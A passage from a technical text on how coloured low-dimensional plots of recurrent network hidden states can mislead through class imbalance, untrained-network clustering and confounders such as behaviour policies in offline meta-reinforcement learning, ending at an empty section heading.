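Class sizes in recordings from an agent are seldom equal. If the agent carries a flag for 25 of the 500 steps in an episode, "carrying" is a 5 per cent class. PCA gives such a class little weight. Put the common class at 0 and the rare class, with share p, at distance d. The overall mean is then pd, and the variance due to the difference between the classes is

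(1 - p)(pd)² + p(d - pd)² = p(1 - p)d²

If the means of two classes are a distance d apart, their separation contributes a variance of 0.25d² when the classes are equal in size, but only 0.0475d², about a fifth as much, when one class makes up 5 per cent of the points. The means would have to be 2.3 times as far apart for the separation to contribute as much variance as it does with equal classes.

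This can hide the separation between classes. Suppose the hidden states in each of two classes have a variance of 3 along two directions unrelated to the label and 1 along every other direction, and the class means are 4 apart along one of the other directions. If the classes are equal in size, the total variance along the direction separating them is 1 + 4 = 5, so it becomes the first principal component and the colours separate. If one class makes up only 5 per cent of the states, that variance is 1 + 0.76 = 1.76, so the direction becomes the third component and is left out of the two-dimensional plot. The two colours then overlap completely, although a flat boundary halfway between the means would put 98 per cent of each class on the correct side. In this example, the plot stops showing the separation once the rare class falls below about 15 per cent.

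LDA has a similar bias when there are more than two classes, because S_B weights each class by its number of points. The plotted directions then mainly separate the largest classes from each other.

In a neighbour embedding, a rare class usually remains visible, but common classes take up most of the area. Both methods even out differences in density, so a class with 19 times as many points tends to cover many times the area, even if its hidden states vary no more in the latent space. Common classes also break up more easily. In the fibre data, the classes with high recall were mostly small, because a small class needs few links to stay connected. One large class split into many pieces at the default settings, and its graph became connected only at a perplexity of about 1,330. A reader could easily mistake those pieces for sub-states that the network has learned.

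### Rare classes in the reading

A common way to put a number on a coloured plot, used in *Using Dimensionality Reduction to Optimize t-SNE* (2019), is the share of points whose nearest neighbour has the same label. With 950 points of one class and 50 of another, purely random labels give

0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

or 90.5 per cent agreement. The paper suggests a refinement, the most frequent label among several neighbours, which makes matters worse. Among 11 neighbours the common class nearly always wins, so random labels give about 95 per cent. Balanced accuracy, the average of the agreement rates in the two classes, exposes both figures. For single neighbours it is the average of 95 and 5 per cent, and for 11 neighbours the average of about 100 and 0, so it is 50 per cent either way.

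Unequal class sizes can also mislead a reader who judges the plot by eye. If 95 per cent of the points share one colour and the labels are random, a cluster of 20 points is entirely that colour with probability 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. With two equal classes, a cluster of 20 would be all one colour about twice in a million. A single-colour patch is therefore much weaker evidence that the hidden states are related to the labels when one class dominates than when the classes are equal.

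Distance consistency has this weakness too. If half of the 50 rare points lie closer to the wrong class centre and all the common points lie closer to their own, the score is still 0.95. Label-Trustworthiness and Label-Continuity give every pair of classes equal weight, but when they use distance consistency, the larger class dominates the score within each pair.

### Drawing order, overlap and palettes

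Ten thousand points with a radius of 2 pixels have a combined area of about four-fifths of a plot 400 pixels square, and hidden states are rarely spread evenly, so many points are hidden under others. Plotting scripts often draw one class after another, which leaves the last class on top. If points lie ten deep in a region and one class makes up 20 per cent of them, drawing that class last makes its colour fill 1 - 0.8^10, or 89 per cent, of the region. If the software draws it first, the class almost disappears. If the software draws the points in random order, the colour fills about 20 per cent of the region, which matches the class's share of the points.

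In *PixelatedScatter*, Guo, Wei and colleagues (2025) review other ways to reduce overlap, each with a drawback. Transparency fails in dense regions, where a few stacked points are already opaque. Plotting only a sample of the points can lose outliers or distort density, depending on which of the two the sampling method preserves. Moving points apart alters the local structure.

The choice of colours also affects the apparent grouping. With a dozen classes, some colours will be similar, and two neighbouring classes in similar colours look like one. Redrawing the plot with the colours reassigned is a quick way to check for this.

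Dividing a continuous label into coloured bins can make an unbroken curve of hidden states look like separate clusters. A network that tracks its position along a corridor may produce such a curve. If the researcher divides the position into four bins and gives each a strong colour, the plot shows four clean patches that look like discrete states. Leaving out the middle of the corridor to make the contrast clearer would create a gap in the curve. Bins of equal width can also produce very unequal classes, such as when an agent spends most of its time near the goal. A continuous palette whose lightness changes evenly avoids these problems.

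### How people judge separation

Bae, Fujiwara and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering How Scatterplot Features Skew Visual Class Separation*, showed 150 people pairs of plots with blue and orange points and asked which plot's colours were more separated. Fifteen people judged each of 600 pairs. On average, about 12 of the 15 agreed, whereas guessing would have split them about nine to six. The measure that had performed best in earlier research matched people's choices only 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

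In *A Taxonomy of Visual Cluster Separation Factors*, Sedlmair, Tatu and colleagues (2012) wanted to compare projections using two published automatic measures but found them unreliable. In a companion study, *Empirical Guidance on Scatterplot and Dimension Reduction Technique Choices*, Sedlmair, Munzner and Tory report that these measures disagreed strongly with two trained coders on half of 816 plots. The study instead relied on the coders, who judged 5,460 coloured classes by eye. A two-dimensional plot often showed the separation well enough. When it didn't, trying another projection was the most promising step, and rotating a three-dimensional plot rarely helped.

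People can thus agree fairly well on whether colours look separated, but they may still be wrong about the latent space. In *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared people's answers with a ground truth from the original data for twelve projection methods. t-SNE and UMAP were best for finding clusters, while linear methods were better for comparing densities. But Xia and colleagues assumed that the labelled classes were clusters, and they chose datasets in which at least one projection visibly separated them. Their results therefore give little evidence of how often people see clusters that don't exist.

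### Making a fairer coloured plot

The most useful correction for unequal classes is to draw the same number of hidden states from each class before computing the projection. In the PCA example, this makes the direction that separates the classes the first component again. Unlike LDA, balancing cannot create a separation when the labels are meaningless, because the balanced sample is then a random subset of the points. With PCA, the researcher can fit the axes to the balanced sample and then plot all the states, but a t-SNE plot has to show only the balanced sample. When the label is constant within an episode, the researcher should balance the number of episodes per class. The caption should give the original class sizes, because the plot no longer shows how often each class occurs.

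Shuffling the drawing order is easy, but with more than a handful of classes, a row of small panels is clearer than one crowded plot. Each panel shows one class in colour on top of all the other points in grey, so no other class can cover it, and the classes don't need different colours.

Any score should appear separately for each class, along with the unweighted average across classes. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* averages its scores within each label first, so that large classes do not dominate. If agreement is 98 per cent in a class with 95 per cent of the points and 20 per cent in a class with the other 5 per cent, overall agreement is 94 per cent, but the unweighted average is 59 per cent. The figure for a rare class is also less certain. With 50 independent points, its standard error can reach 7 percentage points.

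A second panel with the same positions but shuffled labels shows how much apparent order comes from class sizes alone. If one class makes up 95 per cent of the points, this panel will have large areas of nearly uniform colour, and the real plot must look clearly different to show anything more. As before, labels that are constant within an episode should be shuffled between whole episodes, and LDA must be refitted afterwards.

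## Clusters that exist before training

Even with balanced classes and a faithful projection, a plot can show well-separated colours for a network that has learned nothing. A recurrent network with small random weights already groups its hidden states by the most recent inputs, so if a label depends on those inputs, its classes tend to separate before training. A researcher has to compare the trained network with its untrained baseline before claiming that training produced the clusters.

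### Kolen's random networks

In *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, Kolen (1994) used an untrained network with two hidden units, whose weights he drew from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. He fed in all strings of up to eight letters from the Reber grammar, the finite-state grammar that Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had used. The hidden states formed clusters, and a cluster tree grouped them by the last two letters of the input. In this grammar the last two letters always determine the current node, so someone who saw only the clusters and the node labels could easily conclude that the network had learned the grammar.

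Kolen attributes the clusters to the fixed map that each letter applies to the hidden state, which normally reduces volume. The letter T sends any previous state into one small region, and the letter X sends it into another. The next letter shrinks these regions again and moves them, which produces clusters inside clusters. Mathematicians call such a set of maps an iterated function system and use it to draw fractals. Kolen found the same nesting in a second-order network, where each letter also has its own recurrent matrix.

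Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén, in *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*, describe a stripped-down model that makes the nesting easy to calculate. It has no nonlinear function and no learned weights:

h_t = ρ h_(t-1) + (1 - ρ) x_t

Suppose four letters are placed at the corners of a square with sides of 1, and ρ is 0.4. Each letter moves the state 60 per cent of the way to its own corner. After a letter at (0, 0), both coordinates lie between 0 and 0.4, whatever came before. After a letter at (1, 0), the first coordinate lies between 0.6 and 1. The states therefore occupy four squares, one for each possible last letter, with sides of 0.4 and gaps of 0.2 between them. Inside each square, the letter before last determines which of four smaller squares the state is in. These have sides of 0.16 and gaps of 0.08.

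A plot of this model has four clusters, or 16, or 64, depending on how closely one looks. A researcher who expects a certain number of states may be able to find that number by adjusting the number of clusters or the perplexity. *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* analyses these nested patterns as fractals in untrained networks that receive sequences from a finite-state diagram.

### A bound on the distance between two histories

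Let f_s be the update that the network applies when it reads symbol s:

f_s(h) = g(W x_s + U h + b)

The update is a contraction if, for some constant C below 1, it satisfies

|f_s(h) - f_s(h')| ≤ C |h - h'|

for any two hidden states h and h'. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, assume that this holds for every symbol with the same C. Take two histories that begin differently but end with the same r symbols, and let a and b be the hidden states just before the shared ending. After the first shared symbol, the states are at most C|a - b| apart. The second symbol multiplies this by C again, and after r symbols

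distance ≤ C^r |a - b|

The units in their networks use the logistic function, so every activation lies between 0 and 1. The two most distant states possible are opposite corners of an N-dimensional cube, which are √N apart, so

distance ≤ C^r √N

With C = 0.5 and N = 16, the starting distance is at most 4. Five shared symbols reduce it to at most 4 × 0.5^5 = 0.125, and nine reduce it to below 0.01, so to that precision the hidden state depends only on the last nine symbols. Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén prove that a machine that remembers only a fixed number of recent symbols can approximate any contracting network with a smooth output layer as closely as desired. This bias towards recent symbols can also help learning. In *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines*, Hammer and Tiño (2003) prove that contracting networks have a learnability guarantee that recurrent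 networks in general lack.

One valid value for C is the steepest slope of g multiplied by the largest singular value of U, which is the most that U can stretch any vector. The steepest slope of the logistic function is 1/4. If the entries of a 16-by-16 matrix are random numbers between -0.5 and 0.5, its largest singular value is typically a little over 2, so C is slightly more than 0.5.

Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1989), in *Encoding Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, observed the resulting loss of memory in networks with the same range of weights. When they presented one letter repeatedly, an untrained network with three hidden units took an average of three steps to settle to two decimal places, and one with 15 hidden units took eight.

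The bound limits the spread inside a cluster but does not guarantee gaps between clusters. Gaps appear only if different symbols send the hidden states to regions that do not overlap. In the four-corner model, the squares overlap when ρ exceeds 0.5.

### How well untrained clusters predict the next symbol

Tiňo and colleagues measured how much useful information the untrained clusters contain. They fixed a network's weights, ran it over a training sequence, and used k-means, a standard clustering method, to divide the hidden states into at most 300 regions. They then counted how often each symbol followed each region and used the counts to estimate next-symbol probabilities. When the network is untrained, these probabilities still come from the data, but the clusters are not a result of training the network.

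Tiňo and colleagues used networks with 16 hidden units and starting weights between -0.5 and 0.5, and averaged the results over ten runs. Smaller networks could not be trained reliably to match the best Markov models, and networks with 32 units did not do significantly better than those with 16. The Markov models had variable memory, meaning they predicted from the last few symbols and used earlier ones only where that helped.

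The score is the average of -log₄ p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to the symbol that came next. A perfect predictor scores 0, and one that gives all four symbols equal probability scores 1.

The first sequence came from a real laser in a chaotic regime. The researchers assigned each of 10,000 changes in its activity one of four symbols, for a large or small rise or fall, and trained on the first 8,000. The second came from an artificial language with nested strings such as 122443. The first half of each string contains only 1s and 2s, and the second half mirrors it, with a 3 for every 1 and a 4 for every 2. The symbols can't be predicted with certainty until the first 3 or 4 appears, but the first half then determines the rest of the string. The training and test sequences each contained 1,000 random strings.

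| Predictor | Laser | Recursive language |
|---|---|---|
| Best variable-memory Markov model | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Clusters of the untrained network | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Trained network | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Clusters of the trained network | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Ideal predictor | unknown | 0.477 |

On the laser sequence, training raised the typical probability of the correct symbol only from 79 per cent (a score of 0.17) to 82 per cent (a score of 0.14). Plots of the hidden states coloured by the next symbol might therefore look much alike before and after training.

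The recursive language requires memory of symbols that may be far back, which suffix clusters cannot provide. On this language, training closed about four-fifths of the gap between the untrained clusters and the ideal.

A gated network can also perform well with untrained recurrent weights. Ding and Larson (2021), in *On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing*, examined LSTMs that predict from a student's earlier answers whether the next one will be correct. They gave the recurrent layer random weights and trained only the output layer. On a dataset from the ASSISTments tutoring system, this network's area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.79, compared with 0.82 for a fully trained network. On the other five datasets, the difference was also only 0.02 or 0.03. Two older statistical models scored 0.63 and 0.73 on the ASSISTments dataset,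 so most of the LSTM's lead over them did not require training its recurrent weights.

### Do the untrained clusters mean anything?

Kolen concluded that cluster analysis gives no useful insight into how a recurrent network processes information for its task. Because the states of a random network already form clusters, one can always construct an output function that gives each cluster the correct label. Colouring a plot by ground-truth label does much the same thing by hand. A match between clusters and colours shows that the clusters and the labels depend on the same inputs, but not that the network learned the connection.

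Tiňo and colleagues agree that the clusters exist before training but argue that they are meaningful. Strings with the same ending often have similar continuations, so clusters of such strings serve as contexts for prediction, much like those of a variable-memory Markov model. Kolen had also objected that an extracted automaton discards the network's continuous dynamics. Tiňo and colleagues' predictors avoid this because they keep the network running and replace only its output layer.

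The two positions are compatible. The clusters record recent input, which is often useful for prediction, and their existence is not evidence of learning. But Kolen's result does not show that training leaves the clusters unchanged. His tree grouped strings by their last letters, so the states for a single node of the grammar were scattered. A string can reach node 2, for example, with a final T, P or X. The trained three-unit network of Servan-Schreiber and colleagues grouped its states by node instead, so training had merged different histories with the same possible continuations.

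Servan-Schreiber and colleagues also followed this change during training, using a simpler grammar and 15 hidden units. After 100 passes through the training set, the initial clusters for letters with similar continuations had moved together, and their subdivisions by earlier letters had almost disappeared. By about 700 passes, the network again distinguished two occurrences of the same letter when they led to different predictions. For example, an S at the end of a string now lay near a final V and apart from an S earlier in a string.

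A 2007 study by Čerňanský, Makula and Beňušková found a similar change in Elman networks trained on artificial sentences. The hidden states clustered by individual word before training, and by word category and grammatical subcategory afterwards. A plot coloured by category is therefore better evidence of learning than one coloured by word, provided each point is a single hidden state rather than an average over contexts.

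### Labels that recent inputs determine

The network that Omlin and Giles plotted had to reject strings with three zeros in a row. Until a string contains such a run, the automaton's state depends only on whether the string ends in no zeros, one zero or two, which can be determined from the last two symbols. These three states could form separate clusters in an untrained network. The rejecting state is harder to separate, because a string stays rejected no matter what follows. In a contracting network, a rejected string and an accepted one with the same long ending have almost the same hidden state, so their colours would mix.

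An automaton that tracks whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd gives a still stronger test. If the symbols are fair coin flips, the last ten symbols of a long string give no information about this label, so each cluster in the untrained network's plot contains both colours in about equal parts. If the colours separate after training, the network has retained information about the whole string.

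Many labels fall between these extremes. An agent's current room may be visible in its latest observation, and the phase of a task may be inferable from the last few events. A trained agent's hidden states can also cluster by action, but an untrained network's may do the same if the previous action is part of the input. A simple check is to predict the label from the last two or three inputs alone. If this works nearly as well as a probe on the trained network's hidden states, separated colours add little evidence that the network has learned the task structure.

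The input encoding also affects whether clusters exist before training. Ding and Larson show a t-SNE plot of LSTM activations after a student's first answer, with correct answers in blue and incorrect ones in orange. The plot has two clear groups and no subgroups for the skill tested, which suggests that correctness affects the model's activations more than skill does. But correctness is part of the input. If it has its own input entry, random weights can shift all correct answers in the same direction. If each combination of skill and correctness has its own entry, random weights give the combinations unrelated positions, and training would have to bring the correct answers together. The same plot for the untrained network would help show whether training produced the groups.

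### Where the contraction argument fails

The guarantee requires small weights, and how small they must be depends on the number of units. With weights between -0.5 and 0.5, the formula gives a C of slightly more than 0.5 for 16 logistic units but about 1.1 for 64. The hyperbolic tangent has a slope of up to 1, so C would be four times as large with the same weights.

Software libraries now choose the initial weights differently. PyTorch draws them between -1/√N and 1/√N by default, which gives a C of about 1.1 for a plain network with 64 tanh units. Keras starts from a random orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of every vector, so C is exactly 1. The formula doesn't guarantee that differences between histories will shrink in either case.

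Clusters can still form when C is 1 or more, because the formula uses the steepest slope of g and the direction that U stretches most. Real hidden states often fall where g is flatter, and they may point in other directions. But with much larger random weights, a network can become chaotic. Small differences between early inputs then grow, and two histories with a long shared ending can finish far apart. Training can also increase the weights enough to raise C to 1 or more, as it must when a task requires long memory.

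In an LSTM with weights and biases close to zero, the forget gate is about 0.5, so about half of the old cell content survives each step. Many programs start the gate's bias at 1, which raises the surviving share to 73 per cent. After ten steps, about 4 per cent of the content remains, compared with 0.1 per cent when the bias is near zero. *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs* studies randomly initialised gated networks as dynamical systems and reports that gates create slow modes, which are directions in which the state changes only gradually. The clusters of an untrained LSTM or GRU can therefore reflect inputs from much further back than those of a plain network. Neither the bound nor its failure predicts what the plot will look like for a particular modern network, so the researcher has to run the untrained version.

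### Comparing the plots before and after training

A fair comparison uses the weights saved before the first training step. The researcher feeds the same sequences to the trained and untrained networks, records the same time steps, and uses the same labels and projection settings. If the network controls an agent, both versions should receive the same recorded observations and actions, because an untrained agent left to act would encounter different situations. Repeating the comparison with several random initializations shows whether the untrained clusters were peculiar to one of them.

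Differences in scale between untrained and trained networks are easy to miss. In the cluster trees of Servan-Schreiber and colleagues, the largest distance was only about 0.6 before training and more than twice that after 700 passes. Their software scaled each tree automatically, and they warn readers to take this into account. PCA plots with automatic axes have the same problem. t-SNE ignores overall scale, so tiny untrained clusters can look as large and distinct as trained ones. The caption should give the typical distance between hidden states before and after training, and PCA panels can be drawn both at a common scale and at their own.

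When a single PCA is fitted to the trained and untrained versions together, the version with the larger variance, often the trained one, largely determines the axes, and the untrained clusters may shrink to a spot. Fitting PCA to each version on its own is fairer for judging whether the colours separate. A joint fit is useful for following how the states of one network move during training, since each hidden unit keeps its identity throughout the run.

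Probes need the same baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social perception in a dead fish. The paper shows that a simple probe can predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a randomly initialised BERT, a language model. It recommends testing a result against a randomised network of the same architecture as well as against chance. If chance is 50 per cent and a probe scores 85 per cent on the trained network and 83 per cent on the untrained one, training has added little to the probe's accuracy. The paper also suggests comparing the trained network with partly trained networks and with networks in which only one block has random weights, which can help locate where the information arises.

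Some methods embed all stages of training together. *Multiway Multislice PHATE* (Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues, 2024) introduces one called MM-PHATE. Each point represents one hidden unit at one time step and one epoch, or pass through the training data. Before projection, the point's coordinates are the unit's activations on a set of input sequences, rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. MM-PHATE links units that respond similarly at the same step and epoch, and links each unit to itself at other steps and epochs. It then simulates random walks along these links and places points close together if walks starting from them tend to reach the same points.

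Xie and colleagues applied MM-PHATE to a 20-unit LSTM that classified the direction of a monkey's reach from brain recordings. The plot showed a reorganisation between about epochs 40 and 90, roughly when validation accuracy rose and levelled off. MM-PHATE preserved 62 per cent of a unit's five nearest neighbours within each time step and epoch, compared with 44 per cent for t-SNE and 42 per cent for PCA.

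MM-PHATE cannot replace a labelled plot of hidden states, because each point combines a unit's responses to all the sequences and so has no single class to colour it by. The rescaling also hides any growth in activation, and the links between epochs add some continuity to the plot. Xie and colleagues caution that abrupt changes in training may make the plot harder to interpret.

A researcher can track class separation directly by fitting the same probe to the hidden states at each saved stage of training, starting with the untrained network, and plotting its accuracy on new sequences. Clusters may sharpen as task accuracy rises, and the first point shows how much of the separation existed before training. Xie and colleagues tracked probe accuracy this way for the reaching task. It changed little before epoch 30. After that, it rose steadily for later time steps, but for early ones it rose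 only briefly and then fell.

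## Clusters that follow inputs, actions or the way data were collected

Comparing a network with its untrained baseline shows whether training produced a separation, but the clusters may still follow something other than the label. Variables in recorded data are often correlated. If the hidden state encodes only a variable correlated with the label (a confounder), the colours separate just as they would if it encoded the label itself. Changing the projection cannot show which of the two variables separates the points.

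### One gap, two explanations

Suppose a researcher records 200 episodes of an agent in two tasks, A and B, and colours the hidden states by task. In each episode the agent moves either left or right. The table gives the number of episodes for each combination, in recordings where task and movement always go together and in recordings where both movements occur in each task.

| | Left, correlated | Right, correlated | Left, crossed | Right, crossed |
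|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Task B | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Write the task as t and the movement as f, each +1 or -1, and suppose that along some axis of the latent space the hidden state is

h = αt + βf + noise

In the correlated recordings f equals t, so h = (α + β)t + noise. A network that encodes only the task (α = 1, β = 0) and one that encodes only the movement (α = 0, β = 1) produce the same two clusters. In the crossed recordings, the task means are 2α apart and the left and right means are 2β apart. The network that encodes only the movement still produces two clusters, but each contains both tasks in equal parts.

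Most real recordings fall between these extremes. If the movement matches the task in a share q of the episodes, the gap between the task means is 2α + 2β(2q - 1). At q = 0.9, a network that encodes only the movement shows 80 per cent of the gap it would show at q = 1. Each cluster is 90 per cent one colour, and a reader could easily mistake the stray points for occasional network errors. A probe tested on new episodes would also score about 90 per cent, because the new episodes contain the same correlation.

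### State and action in Ring World

In *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning*, Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues (2026) coloured the same hidden states in two ways, by the true state and by the agent's previous action. In their Ring World experiments, an agent moves one step clockwise or counter-clockwise at a time around a circle of ten states. It observes a 1 in one marked state and a 0 in all the others, so it must track how far it has moved since the last 1.

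The network learns 20 predictions about when the next 1 would appear if the agent kept moving in one direction. If the marked state is d steps away in that direction, the correct prediction is γ^(d-1), where γ takes ten values from 0 to 0.9. At γ = 0.9, the target is 1 at one step away and 0.81 at three. The ten states have different targets, so an accurate network has to represent them differently. The previous action does not affect the targets once the state is known.

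The study compares several ways of feeding the previous action into a recurrent network. The additive version adds a term to the usual update:

h_t = g(W x_t + U h_(t-1) + V a_(t-1) + b)

With two possible actions, V a_(t-1) is one of two fixed vectors. In the multiplicative version, each action has its own weight matrices:

h_t = g(W_a x_t + U_a h_(t-1))

If a network stores the agent's position as an angle on a circle, a clockwise step should rotate the hidden state by 36 degrees and a counter-clockwise step should rotate it back by the same amount. A network with two matrices, one for each action, can do this directly. The additive network has only one matrix U, and adding a fixed vector for each action cannot reverse a rotation. It therefore has to rely on the nonlinearity of g. For example, each action could push different units into the flat part of the function, which would leave information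 about the action in the hidden state.

Schlegel and colleagues gave the two networks roughly equal numbers of weights, with 15 hidden units in the additive network and 12 in the multiplicative one. They trained each for 300,000 steps in 50 runs. The multiplicative network had the lowest average prediction error, and the additive network had the highest among the simple recurrent designs that learned the task with the action as input. The multiplicative network also learned well when the training signal reached only six steps back, fewer than the number of states in the ring. Its advantage depends on the task. The multiplicative design did no better than the others in a T-shaped maze where the agent had to remember a cue whose meaning did not depend on its actions.

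After training, the researchers recorded 1,000 more hidden states and plotted them using t-SNE with a perplexity of 30. In the additive network's best run, the plot separated the true states but also split them strongly by previous action. With the same random seed, the multiplicative network's hidden states clustered by true state, and a few of the clusters split slightly by action. In the run with median performance, the additive network did not separate the true states at all, while the multiplicative network's plot was similar to its earlier one.

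The split by action might have been temporary, so the researchers also plotted the hidden states at several points in training. After 100,000 steps, the multiplicative network still clearly separated hidden states by the action that led to them. By 300,000 steps, most of these groups had merged, leaving one cluster per state. The additive network still separated hidden states by action after 500,000 steps.

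These plots are easier to interpret because the agent moved at random. It was equally likely to have entered any state from either side, so its previous action was independent of its state. If it had always taken the shortest route to the marked state, it would have entered the states on one side by clockwise moves and those on the other by counter-clockwise moves. A network that stored only the last action would then have produced separate clusters for the two halves of the ring.

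t-SNE probably exaggerates the splits by action. The 1,000 points cover 20 combinations of state and action, or about 50 each, so a point's 30 or so neighbours can all come from its own combination. A tiny effect of the action on the hidden state could then appear as a wide gap. This applies to both networks, so the contrast between them is still informative, but it does not show that the split by action caused the additive network's errors. An output layer can ignore a difference that it does not need.

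### When every task has its own policy

Offline meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on stored experience from many tasks so that it can adapt to new ones. A context encoder turns a set of recorded transitions, the context, into a vector z, which the agent's policy uses to choose actions that suit the task. Each transition consists of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s'. Researchers usually collect the data by training a separate agent on each task, so the policy that collected the data, called the behaviour policy, is correlated with the task.

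Yuan and Lu (2022), in *Robust Task Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, describe a problem that arises when tasks differ in where the agent should go. The behaviour policy that collects each task's dataset moves towards that task's goal, so an encoder can tell the datasets apart by the direction of movement without using the rewards.

Suppose the task t is +1 for "go north" and -1 for "go south", the action a is coded the same way, and the reward is r = ta. If each behaviour policy has mastered its task, then a = t and r = 1 in every stored transition. The tasks differ in their rewards, but the reward never varies in the data. An encoder that outputs only the action a therefore separates the tasks perfectly, as does one that outputs ra, the correct rule.

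Suppose the trained agent explores by going north in both tasks. The encoder that outputs ra still identifies the task, but the one that outputs a produces the same vector for both. Plots of the stored data would show two clean clusters for either encoder, while plots of the exploration data would show them only for the encoder that outputs ra.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Information Theoretic Framework of Context-Based Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe the problem in terms of information. They divide a transition X into a behaviour part, X_b = (s, a), and a task part, X_t = (r, s'). The information that z carries about the transition is then

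I(Z; X) = I(Z; X_t | X_b) + I(Z; X_b)

I(Z; X_b) measures how much information z carries about the state and action. I(Z; X_t | X_b) measures how much more it carries about the reward and next state. In the north-south example, the output of the encoder that returns the action a carries 1 bit about the transition, all of it about the state and action. It also carries 1 bit about the task, the maximum for two equally common tasks. Measuring how much information z carries about the task in the stored data therefore exposes the confounder no better than a plot does.

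Most real datasets are less extreme, because they include each agent's early, unskilled attempts.

### Returns with familiar and unfamiliar context

FOCAL, a method from 2021, trains its encoder with a loss that depends on the distance d between the vectors for two contexts:

same task: d²

different tasks: β / (d^n + ε)

Minimising this loss pulls contexts from the same task together and pushes those from different tasks apart. Li and colleagues argue that this amounts to maximising all of I(Z; X), including the information about behaviour.

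Later methods try to make z depend less on the behaviour policy. Yuan and Lu's CORRO contrasts transitions that share a state and an action but have different, artificially generated rewards or next states. Li and colleagues' UNICORN combines FOCAL's loss with a decoder that predicts the reward and next state from z, s and a. *Generalizable Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Data Limitations* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduced GENTLE, which also uses a decoder. GENTLE trains on artificial transitions that combine states from many tasks' datasets with the current agent's actions, and a model of each task predicts the outcomes.

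*Entropy Regularized Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Nakhaeinezhadfard, Scannell and Pajarinen, 2024) proposes ER-TRL, which trains the encoder so that z contains as little information as possible about the actions the behaviour policy would choose. MetaSTAR, the method in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models*, adds a model that predicts how the environment will change.

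None of these five encoders is recurrent. CORRO, GENTLE, UNICORN and ER-TRL encode transitions individually, and CORRO, GENTLE and ER-TRL then combine the results by an average or a weighted sum. MetaSTAR uses a transformer that processes the whole sequence. A recurrent encoder also processes whole sequences, and an experiment by Yuan and Lu suggests that this makes the problem worse. On a running task with context from unfamiliar policies, FOCAL scored -204 when it encoded whole trajectories, and -208 with a contrastive loss like CORRO's. A simplified CORRO that encoded single transitions scored -98 (closer to zero is better).

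All five papers include Ant-Dir, where a simulated four-legged robot has to run in a given direction, and all compare their method with FOCAL. The table shows average returns when the context comes from each task's own data and when it comes from other policies. For CORRO and UNICORN, these other policies come from agents trained on various tasks, while for the rest, the agent collects its own context. Scales differ between papers, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

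| New method in the paper | FOCAL, task's own data | FOCAL, other policies | New method, task's own data | New method, other policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORRO | 110 | 54 | 157 | 155 |
| GENTLE (training tasks) | 490 | 188 | 570 | 596 |
| UNICORN | 217 | 173 | 267 | 236 |
| ER-TRL (familiar range of tasks) | 61 | 42 | 69 | 54 |
| MetaSTAR | 194 | 115 | 236 | 230 |

FOCAL's return fell by 20 to 62 per cent when the context came from other policies, while no new method lost more than 22 per cent. Showing FOCAL's weaknesses helped each paper's case for its own method, but the drop appears consistently across different datasets and implementations.

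Two further results support the idea that the encoder relies on the behaviour policy. Zhou and colleagues first trained on data from expert agents only. When they trained FOCAL's encoder on data from five stages of each agent's training, FOCAL's return with self-collected context rose from 188 to 353. GENTLE's return hardly changed, presumably because its artificial transitions already varied the behaviour. Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues found that their penalty on policy information tended to help more in environments where the expert policies differed more between tasks. The correlations were 0.75 for familiar tasks and 0.69 for unfamiliar ones, but with so few environments neither was significant at the 5 per cent level.

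### Plots of stored and newly collected data

Yuan and Lu made their t-SNE plot from stored data for Half-Cheetah-Vel, in which a simulated two-legged animal has to run at a target speed between 0 and 3. They took 200 transitions from each test task's own dataset and coloured them by target speed. The vectors from their method, CORRO, formed a curve ordered by speed, and the competing methods separated the tasks less well.

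However, an agent trained to run at a speed of 2 runs at about that speed much of the time, and the simulator's state normally includes the body's velocity. An encoder could therefore produce a similar curve from the current speed alone, without using rewards.

The returns are more informative. With familiar context, CORRO scored -34 and FOCAL -38. With context from policies trained on other tasks, CORRO fell to -90 and FOCAL to -204, so CORRO was more robust but still did much worse than before. When a random policy collected the context, the two methods scored about the same (-43 and -42). This may be because each training dataset began with nearly random behaviour, which looks alike across tasks, so the encoders had to use rewards to tell those transitions apart.

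Zhou and colleagues instead plotted 400 vectors per task from context that the trained agents had collected themselves in ten Ant-Dir test tasks. GENTLE's vectors formed a distinct cluster for each task, but the colours were mixed for FOCAL, CORRO and a third method, BOReL. CORRO's plots are thus orderly for stored data but not for newly collected data, as expected from the north-south example.

This comparison is only indirect, because the environments and training data also differed. In Zhou and colleagues' version of Ant-Dir, CORRO's return was close to zero even with context from the task's own data, so CORRO may have failed there for other reasons. FOCAL is a clearer case, because it performed well in the training tasks with stored context but poorly with self-collected context, and its plot of self-collected context was mixed. Plotting the same encoder's vectors for both kinds of context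 would test the explanation directly.

The number of transitions behind each point also affects how tight the clusters look. Yuan and Lu plotted single transitions, while encoders such as the one in GENTLE average over a context of many transitions. Averaging 200 independent transitions would shrink the random scatter by a factor of about 14, even if each transition carried no more information about the task.

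### Better-looking clusters with lower returns

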